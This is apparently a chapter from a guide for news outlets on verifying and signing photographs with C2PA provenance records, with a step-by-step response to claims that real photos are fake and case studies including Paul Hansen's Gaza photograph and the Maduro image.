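An outlet should never show readers an invalid record on its own site. Its publishing software can test each copy of a photograph before it goes live and remove any record that fails. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, an honest post did far better with no record than with an invalid one.

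Most pictures have no camera record to show, and the BBC has a sensible way to handle them. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes a trial on BBC Verify stories in which the BBC signed the results of its journalists' manual checks together with the picture. The trial concentrated on pictures and videos from the public, which need checking anyway. Readers see where the picture came from and how the journalists checked it, and can follow a link to a public validator. People interviewed for the BBC's research ideally wanted an independent body to do the checking, which a newsroom can't arrange every day but can arrange in a dispute.

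Elsewhere, the outlet has little control over how the record is displayed. Young and colleagues give examples of how four platforms displayed the same AI-generated image with Content Credentials in February 2026. LinkedIn showed an icon automatically, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed labels after the person posting the image opted in. Sending readers to an outside checker is a poor substitute. In a British government trial of Content Credentials that began in October 2026, Government Communications suggests checking its content with Adobe's Inspect tool. Journalists and fact-checkers may do that, but hardly anybody else will, given how few people clicked on an explanation in the same window.

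### When someone calls a real photograph fake

An outlet can't answer every accusation, and answering one that nobody has noticed only draws attention to it. Once a claim is spreading, the order of the outlet's steps matters because some evidence disappears quickly.

1. Secure the original. Ask the photographer not to wipe the memory card, and copy the whole sequence from it. Hash every file, write down who has copies, and work only on duplicates. If the picture came from an iPhone in Reference mode, save the negative before the phone deletes it.
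2. Compare the published picture with the original, and the original with the frames on either side.
3. Collect other people's pictures of the scene. Agencies, rival photographers, live streams and passers-by all count, and the best ones come from people with no reason to help the outlet.
4. Give the files to an outside expert, with a narrow question such as "Does the published picture contain anything that is absent from the original?" Agree beforehand to publish the answer, whatever it is.
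5. Put everything on one page at a permanent address, including the gaps.

In step 2, software lines up the two pictures and divides the brightness of each point in the published version by its brightness in the original. If an editor has lightened a wall, neighbouring points that measured 100 and 104 might become 150 and 156, a ratio of 1.5 at both. Toning gives ratios that change gradually across the picture or depend smoothly on the original brightness. If somebody has pasted a face over the wall, the same two points might become 60 and 171, with ratios of 0.6 and 1.64, and the jumps in the ratio will trace the outline of the face. An editor can view the ratios as a map without following the arithmetic.

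The outlet can publish the uncropped picture and the frames taken just before and after it within the hour, once it has done the checks on faces and locations described earlier. Experts need days, so in the meantime the outlet should say what it has asked them.

Publishing the gaps in a photograph's record is uncomfortable but worth doing. If the camera's clock was wrong or two frames are missing, a hostile reader will find out anyway and present it as a discovery. Trusting News' *In AI age, explain how you verify visuals* argues that because anybody can write that they have verified a picture, a newsroom has to explain how it did so, and put the explanation or a link to it wherever the picture appears.

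#### Paul Hansen's Gaza photograph

In February 2013 the Swedish photographer Paul Hansen won World Press Photo of the Year with a picture of men carrying the bodies of two small children through an alley in Gaza City. That May, Neal Krawetz, who later worked on the UMBC study of C2PA, argued from a published JPEG that the picture was a composite. The file's metadata listed several conversions from raw files, which suggested that several pictures had been combined, and the light on the mourners' faces seemed wrong for the position of the sun.

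Hansen said all the conversions came from a single raw file, developed at different brightnesses and layered to even out the light in the alley. World Press Photo gave the raw file to outside experts, including Eduard de Kam and Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics. They found that parts of the prize-winning picture had been lightened or darkened a good deal, but everything in it was exactly where it was in the raw file, which ruled out a composite.

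An accurate editing log had helped to start the dispute, because it recorded the number of conversions without making clear that they came from the same source file. A C2PA manifest can identify each source file by its hash, and the same hash listed three times would have supported Hansen at once. But a reader who saw only "combined several images" would have been misled again.

The raw file couldn't settle whether Hansen had toned the picture too heavily, because that is a question about rules, and photographers kept arguing about it. World Press Photo began requiring original files with the next contest.

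#### Kamala Harris's crowd

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, held a rally at an airport near Detroit. Four days later Donald Trump claimed that nobody had been waiting at her plane and that a picture of the crowd was made with AI. He argued that the plane's shiny side would have reflected the crowd if it had been there. The reflection showed no people because the crowd was standing some way back, and a curved fuselage mostly reflects the tarmac near it.

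Harris's campaign correctly said that a staff member had taken the picture and that nobody had altered it. The statement carried little weight because it came from one side in an election, and the original file would have come from the same people. Agency photographers and live video had recorded the same crowd from other positions, which was much stronger evidence that the picture was real. Farid also examined the picture and found no sign of AI generation.

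The order of evidence was therefore the reverse of that in the Hansen case, where the file was decisive. When dozens of cameras cover a public event, an editor should go to step 3 first and spend less time on forensics.

#### Ukraine's public broadcaster

A wartime broadcaster can't go through five steps for every clip. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, signs its journalism and explained why at the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. Kodera (小寺, 2026), reporting on the summit in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), describes the purpose of C2PA shifting from exposing fakes to signing what is real.

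Signing probably helps Suspilne most in disputes over whether a report is really its own. If an opponent calls a genuine report fake, the broadcaster can point to a file it signed before the dispute began. To answer someone who thinks Suspilne invented the scene, it needs the camera's files, as any other publisher would.

The signatures also have to reach viewers. Kodera notes that Adobe Premiere keeps the records but specialised news-editing programs don't, and that Japanese broadcasters can't carry them in the television signal. Two of the remedies Kodera lists are cheap: writing C2PA support into the requirements for new equipment, and measuring what share of records survives newsroom processing.

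### A supplied picture with no original

Sometimes the outlet itself doubts a photograph. In January 2026 Donald Trump posted a picture that supposedly showed Nicolás Maduro, the captured Venezuelan leader, in handcuffs aboard a US warship. *The New York Times* had no original, neighbouring frames or other photographer to consult. It published the picture, and the next day its director of photography, Meaghan Looram, explained why.

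According to Trusting News, Looram described how the picture desk had judged this image alongside others said to show Maduro in custody. The desk rejected the others after checking them with an AI detector and by eye. Maduro's clothes differed between pictures, and an aircraft window looked wrong. Looram was much less definite about Trump's picture. "Currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images," Looram wrote, so the editors had to make a judgment and give readers the context. They decided the picture was newsworthy enough to publish with caveats.

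This was a reasonable decision, because the president's post was news even if the picture was doubtful. It also suggests that the caption should claim only that Trump posted the image at a certain time, since the outlet can't vouch that it shows Maduro on a ship. Publishing the whole post, with the account name in the frame, makes that clearer than publishing the photograph alone with a credit underneath. The agency credit in Adena and colleagues' experiment barely changed what people believed about a picture, so a caveat in small type may not do much either. Official accounts can be inaccurate, as the White House's altered arrest photograph showed later the same month.

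Reuters had an easier task that month with an image said to show Renee Good just before an immigration officer killed her in Minneapolis. It had verified photographs of the scene, so it could list the mismatches in her position in the car, her expression and the background. It also consulted experts. An outlet with a reference picture can often call an image false, but without one it can usually say only that it couldn't confirm the image and explain what it tried.

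Outlets need to take particular care when signing pictures like these. If the *Times* signed the Maduro image as it would sign a staff photograph, the signature would stay with the file as it spread online and look like an endorsement. As the BBC's method suggests, the outlet can instead sign its notes along with the picture, stating who posted it and that nobody supplied an original. It should also keep asking for the original. If the file arrives months later, the outlet can examine it, add the result to the same page and change the caption.
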